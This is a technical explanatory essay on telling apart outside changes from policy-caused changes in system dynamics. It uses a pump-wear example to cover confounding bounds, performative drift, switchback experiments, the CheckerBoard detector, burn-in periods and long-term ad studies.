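The analyst can still ask how strong hidden confounding would have to be to explain a difference. For memoryless hidden variables, Bruns-Smith limits this strength with a number Γ. Knowing the hidden variable u can multiply or divide the odds of an action by at most Γ. The listening operator runs the pump hard half the time, so the overall odds are 1 to 1. They are 4 to 1 for oiled pumps and 1 to 4 for dry ones, so Γ is 4. Given the operator's observed wear rate of 0.16, Bruns-Smith's constraints allow a rate between 0.10 and 0.40 under a controller that cannot sense the oil. The controller's rate of 0.25 is therefore compatible with a fixed pump. If Γ were at most 1.5, the range would be 0.13 to 0.20, and a rate of 0.25 would point to a real change.

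The choice of Γ has to come from knowledge of the operator. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023) point out in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders* that observational data cannot test such a limit. Bruns-Smith found existing bounds too wide for practical use when hidden variables persist.

Measuring the suspected variable is often more informative. In the first example, suppose a technician checked the oil before 50 randomly chosen hard steps under each policy. She would expect to find 10 dry pumps under the old policy and 30 under the new one, a difference with a chi-square statistic of 16.7. The analyst would then know that the mix of pumps had shifted, and with more inspections could compare wear between the policies separately for dry and oiled pumps. However, the technician must check pumps under the old policy before the changeover, and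 her checks can't detect a hidden cause that nobody thought to measure.

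## What a rejection says about the cause

Suppose inspections have ruled out hidden differences such as dry bearings, and the test still rejects. The probability that hard running wears out an "ok" pump has risen from 0.20 to 0.30. The kernel has changed, but the test cannot show why. Grit may have entered the water, or months of hard running under the new policy may have cracked the pump's mounting. Engineers need to know which, because going back to the old policy would prevent further cracking but would not remove the grit.

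### Outside changes and policy-caused changes

The grit is an exogenous shift. The cracked mounting is a *policy-caused mechanism change*, meaning that the deployed policy changed the kernel itself. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced a framework in which deploying a policy can alter both the rewards and the transition probabilities. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each policy π its own kernel, P_π. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024), Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues let the kernel depend on the previous kernel as well as the policy, because the users of an online platform tend to adapt gradually.

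A policy can cause a change in the dynamics even if, as argued earlier, it affects the next state only through the action, because its earlier actions can crack a pump. If the log had recorded the crack as part of the state, the kernel might not have changed at all, and the policy would only have made cracked pumps more common. The analyst's choice of what to include in the state therefore partly determines whether the crack counts as hidden state or as a new mechanism. In both cases, engineers have to find out whether the policy caused the crack.

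*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes *passive* non-stationarity, which comes from outside the system, from *active* non-stationarity, which results from the system's own past actions. A mixture of the two is *hybrid*. In the paper's example, a robot earns 10 a day by running or 8 by walking, but running wears out its motors and lowers all later rewards. A method that attributes the decline to outside causes will choose running every day, because running always earns more that day. If each day of running cut later rewards by 1 percent, 100 days of running would earn about 634, compared with 800 for walking.

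Research on predictive models uses another pair of terms. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls a change in the data *performative drift* if a deployed model caused it and *intrinsic drift* otherwise. Performative drift can occur without a new kernel. In an example from *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a hospital's triage system changes which patients arrive but not the relation between symptoms and illnesses. The table applies both sets of terms to the pump.

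| What happened | Kernel | Drift | Non-stationarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New policy runs the pump hard more often | Fixed | Performative | None |
| Grit enters the water | Changed | Intrinsic | Passive |
| Hard running cracks the mounting | Changed | Performative | Active |
| Grit enters and the mounting cracks | Changed | Both | Hybrid |

### Separating the policy from the date

Recording the policy version V and the calendar time D separately, instead of under one "before" or "after" label, gives two hypotheses to test:

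S' ⊥ V | (S, A, D) and S' ⊥ D | (S, A, V).

The first compares policies at the same date, and the second compares dates under the same policy.

Suppose a company randomly assigned half of its pumps to each policy in January. If the new policy cracks mountings, it does so by the end of February, and the damage stays constant after that. If grit enters the water, it does so on 1 April. The table gives the chance that hard running wears a pump that starts in the "ok" state under each explanation.

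| | Grit: March | Grit: April | Cracks: March | Cracks: April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| New policy | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Grit makes the wear rate depend on the date but not on the policy, while cracks make it depend on the policy but not on the date. With 500 hard steps in each cell and counts equal to their expected values, comparing wear rates of 0.20 and 0.30 gives a chi-square statistic of 13.3.

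If the company had instead switched every pump on 1 April, it would have data only for the old policy in March and the new policy in April. The rates for those two cells are 0.20 and 0.30 under both explanations, so no amount of data from them could distinguish the explanations.

The causes can also interact. If grit harms only pumps with cracked mountings, the rate is 0.30 for the new policy in April and 0.20 in the other three cells. The extra wear then requires both causes, so engineers could prevent it by removing either one.

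V needs to describe a pump's history, so the log should include which policies each pump has run under and for how long. A pump that switched to the new policy yesterday has had no time to crack. Random assignment also matters because, if engineers had given the new policy to the oldest pumps, age could explain the difference between the rows.

### Alternating the policies

Running both policies side by side can fail when the pumps affect each other. If running pumps hard stirs up sediment in a shared pipe, pumps under the old policy will wear faster too, and damage from the new policy will look like an effect of the date. A *switchback experiment* avoids this by switching the whole system between policies in successive blocks of time. In *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022), Hu and Wager trace the design to studies from around 1940 that alternated the diets of dairy cows.

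If the policies alternate often enough, each runs in both clean and gritty water. Choosing the policy for each block at random is safer than a fixed rotation, which might coincide with a regular cycle in the water supply. Random choice also prevents engineers from switching to the new policy when they notice trouble.

Total wear depends on how often each policy runs the pump hard, so engineers can schedule the same few hard test steps from "ok" in every block and compare only the results of those steps. The action in those steps is the same under both policies, so a difference must come from what the policies did earlier.

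A long log may contain little independent evidence. Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, give the example of a ride-hailing company that tests two fares on 20,000 requests in blocks of 1,000, and so makes only 20 independent assignments.

Their test groups neighbouring blocks into sections before the experiment, then keeps only the sections that had one policy throughout. It drops the first m periods of each section, when the previous policy may still have an effect. It then redraws the policy for each remaining section many times and checks how unusual the real result is. With fair coin tosses and two blocks per section, 20 blocks make ten sections, of which about five remain. Five sections have 32 possible assignments, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/32, or about 0.03. The false-alarm guarantee holds for an experiment of any length if effects last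 at most m periods and nobody reacts to a policy before it starts.

### The CheckerBoard method

Gower-Winter and colleagues developed CheckerBoard to detect performative drift, in which a model's predictions change the cases that arrive later in a stream. For example, approving loan applicants with a certain profile may attract more applicants like them. The method replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern and checks whether later cases follow it.

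1. Divide the range of one feature, such as income, into groups. Predict class 1 for every case in one group and class 0 for every case in the next. Swap the predictions after a set number of cases, called a trial.
2. For each trial and class, measure how the density of the class changed between the first and last cases. Do this separately for correct and incorrect predictions.
3. Compare the two sets of changes with a Mann–Whitney test, which uses their ranks.

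If correct predictions attract similar cases, density should rise where the predictions were correct. Outside drift should affect both sets about equally if it is unrelated to the swaps.

Most of the experiments used simulated streams of 100,000 cases, with 1,000 cases per trial and a window of 100 cases at each end. Each time a type of case received a particular prediction, the simulator made that type more common by an amount σ. In one variant, only one of the two classes responded to predictions. The method detected drift in 72 percent of 50 runs at σ = 0.001 and in 94 percent at σ = 0.01. At σ = 0.0001 it raised an alarm in 10 percent of runs, the same as with no performative drift. Across all the experiments, the false-alarm rate ranged from 0 to 20 percent, although each test had a nominal level of 1 percent. An alarm from a test with a 20 percent false-alarm rate would be weak evidence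 that the model caused a change, though the researchers consider these rates low.

Longer trials generally gave the feedback more time to develop and raised the detection rate. Sudden outside changes did little harm unless they came more often than the swaps. Gradual drift also had little effect in the simulations, but the researchers describe how it could cause a false detection. If a cluster of cases drifts from one group into the next before a trial ends, the density changes as it would under feedback.

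CheckerBoard also works poorly alongside a model that is already influencing the data. Its detection rate fell from 100 to 58 percent when an ordinary classifier handled a quarter of the cases, and to 4 percent when the classifier handled half. The classifier had pushed the stream towards a stable state in which its predictions caused little further change. ADWIN, a standard drift detector, did better when paired with this classifier, but it cannot distinguish performative from intrinsic drift.

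No public data set has known performative drift, so the researchers added it to three real ones. CheckerBoard detected nearly all but the weakest drift in data on water quality and loans. It failed on the credit card data, where only 0.172 percent of cases were fraudulent.

The method deliberately gives some people wrong predictions, which may be unacceptable in lending or medicine. It also measures how common each class is, not what follows a given state and action, so an alarm could reflect a shift caused by the policy while the kernel stayed fixed. To use the idea on a pump, engineers would alternate the policies and compare next states after the same test steps.

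In a follow-up, *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) assign each prediction by a coin toss and test whether it influences its own outcome. They need to randomise because a model gives different predictions to different kinds of cases, whose outcomes would differ anyway. But such influence is not evidence that the kernel has changed, and neither is a difference in wear between hard and gentle running.

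Their sample-size formula is still useful for comparing randomly assigned policies. For outcome rates α₀ and α₁, the number of cases per group is

N = χ² × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²],

where χ² is the usual rejection threshold, 3.84. For wear rates of 0.20 and 0.30, N is 144. At that size the expected difference only just reaches the threshold, so the power is about 50 percent. A power of 80 percent takes about 294 cases per group. If cracking varies from pump to pump, many test steps on one pump cannot replace tests on many pumps.

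### Effects that build up or persist

Alternating between policies can hide a slow response to them. Suppose that each day under a policy moves the chance of wear after hard running one tenth of the way towards that policy's long-run level, which is 0.20 for the old policy and 0.30 for the new one. This is a simple case of the gradual change that Rank and colleagues study. If the policies alternate weekly, the chance eventually averages 0.245 in the old policy's weeks and 0.255 in the new policy's weeks, a gap of less than a tenth of the long-run difference. Both averages are well above the 0.20 from before the experiment, so an analyst could easily attribute to the date an increase in wear that the new policy caused.

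Longer blocks help, and so does a *burn-in*, a period after each switch that the analyst leaves out. With 60-day blocks and a 30-day burn-in, the averages are about 0.201 and 0.299.

Hu and Wager analyse burn-ins for systems in which the outside world may change arbitrarily but the influence of past actions fades exponentially, which excludes effects that accumulate or persist. Without a burn-in, the error of the usual estimate shrinks no faster than T^(−1/3), where T is the length of the experiment, so halving the error takes at least eight times as much data. With a suitable burn-in, the error shrinks at the rate √(log T / T), and halving it takes a little over four times as much data.

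Liu and Zhong test whether a proposed burn-in of m periods is too short. After dropping the first m periods of a section, they check whether the remaining outcomes still depend on the policy in the last block of the previous section. They start with the shortest proposed value and stop at the first one the test does not reject. The rejected values are probably too short, but the value they stop at may be too short as well, because the test can lack power. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) instead compares effect estimates from two experiments designed for different carryover lengths.

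A burn-in period does not help if the damage is permanent. Suppose one pump runs under the old, new, old and new policies, and the first block under the new policy cracks the mounting. The wear rates are 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.30, but they would be the same if grit had arrived at the start of the second block and stayed. To distinguish these causes, engineers need separate groups of pumps with different histories, even though the groups can affect each other.

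Google researchers faced a similar problem when they studied whether showing people more ads taught them to ignore ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a *post-period*, in which two groups with different histories receive the same treatment at the same time. Any remaining difference between the groups comes from their earlier exposure. For the pumps, engineers would run both groups under one policy, or give them the same test steps, and compare wear rates.

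A post-period gives results only after the experiment ends, which can take months. To follow changes as they developed, the researchers also drew a new group of users each day from a large pool that normally received the old treatment. They gave this group the new treatment for one day and compared it with users who had received it all along. Both groups had the same treatment that day, but their histories with it differed. In ten such comparisons, users' willingness to click on advertisements moved towards a new level along roughly exponential curves. Partly because of these studies, Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

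*Novelty and Primacy* (2021) separates the same influences with a regression,

outcome = α + β_t + I × (τ + δ_{t−t₀}) + noise,

where I is 1 for the treated group and 0 for the control group. The term β_t captures changes that affect everyone at date t, τ is the immediate effect of the treatment, and δ is the effect of the time since it began at t₀. For pumps given the same test steps, β_t would include the grit and δ the cracks. Without a control group, and with one starting date for all the pumps, β_t and δ could not be separated. Even with a control group, the regression assumes that outside changes affect both groups equally. If grit harms cracked pumps more, δ will include part of its effect.

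Starting the new policy on different dates for different pumps provides more same-day comparisons between long and short exposure. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) combines all such comparisons, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In 100 simulations based on clicks by 41,768 users, its 95 percent intervals for the change since first exposure averaged 0.38 wide, compared with 0.76 for Google's daily comparison and 1.08 for a method that used only users who had joined at the start.

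Analysts should also track who leaves. In another set of simulations, extra advertisements had almost no long-term effect on clicks per active user, but they drove users away and reduced total future value. If badly cracked pumps similarly leave the fleet, the wear rate among the remaining pumps will understate the damage.

### Examining an alarm

Each check below relies on the earlier ones, so the order matters.

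1. Check the recording and the conditioning set. Confirm that sensors, commands and version labels mean the same thing in both regimes, that no results are missing selectively, and that the conditioning set includes every recorded cause of the next state. Hohnhold and colleagues gave both groups the same treatment before an experiment began, because any difference at that stage pointed to a fault in the set-up.
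2. Check the model and its regressions. The new policy may have reached state-action pairs where the model was always poor. Repeat the test on pairs that both policies visited often, with simple counts if possible, and run the whole procedure on simulated logs with a fixed kernel. If the alarm disappears on the common pairs, collect more data on the others before deciding whether the pump changed there.
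3. Look for hidden state, since a new policy can change the observed kernel by changing the mix of hidden conditions. Inspect a random sample of pumps, and find out whether anyone choosing actions used information that the log lacks.
4. Look for the cause. A diagnosis of concept shift from WATCH, for example, leaves this step still to do. Check the filters for grit and the mountings for cracks, then compare policies at the same date and dates under the same policy.

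After a single switch, engineers can still create the missing comparison by returning a random half of the pumps to the old policy. If wear in that half falls back to 0.20 while the other half stays at 0.30, the new policy caused the increase. If both halves stay at 0.30, the cause could be grit or permanent cracks. To find out which, engineers can take spare pumps that have never run under the new policy and run them under the old policy in the same water. The spares should wear at a rate of 0.30 if the cause is grit and 0.20 if it is cracks. They need to match the other pumps in age and model, and there need to be enough of them to tell the two rates apart.
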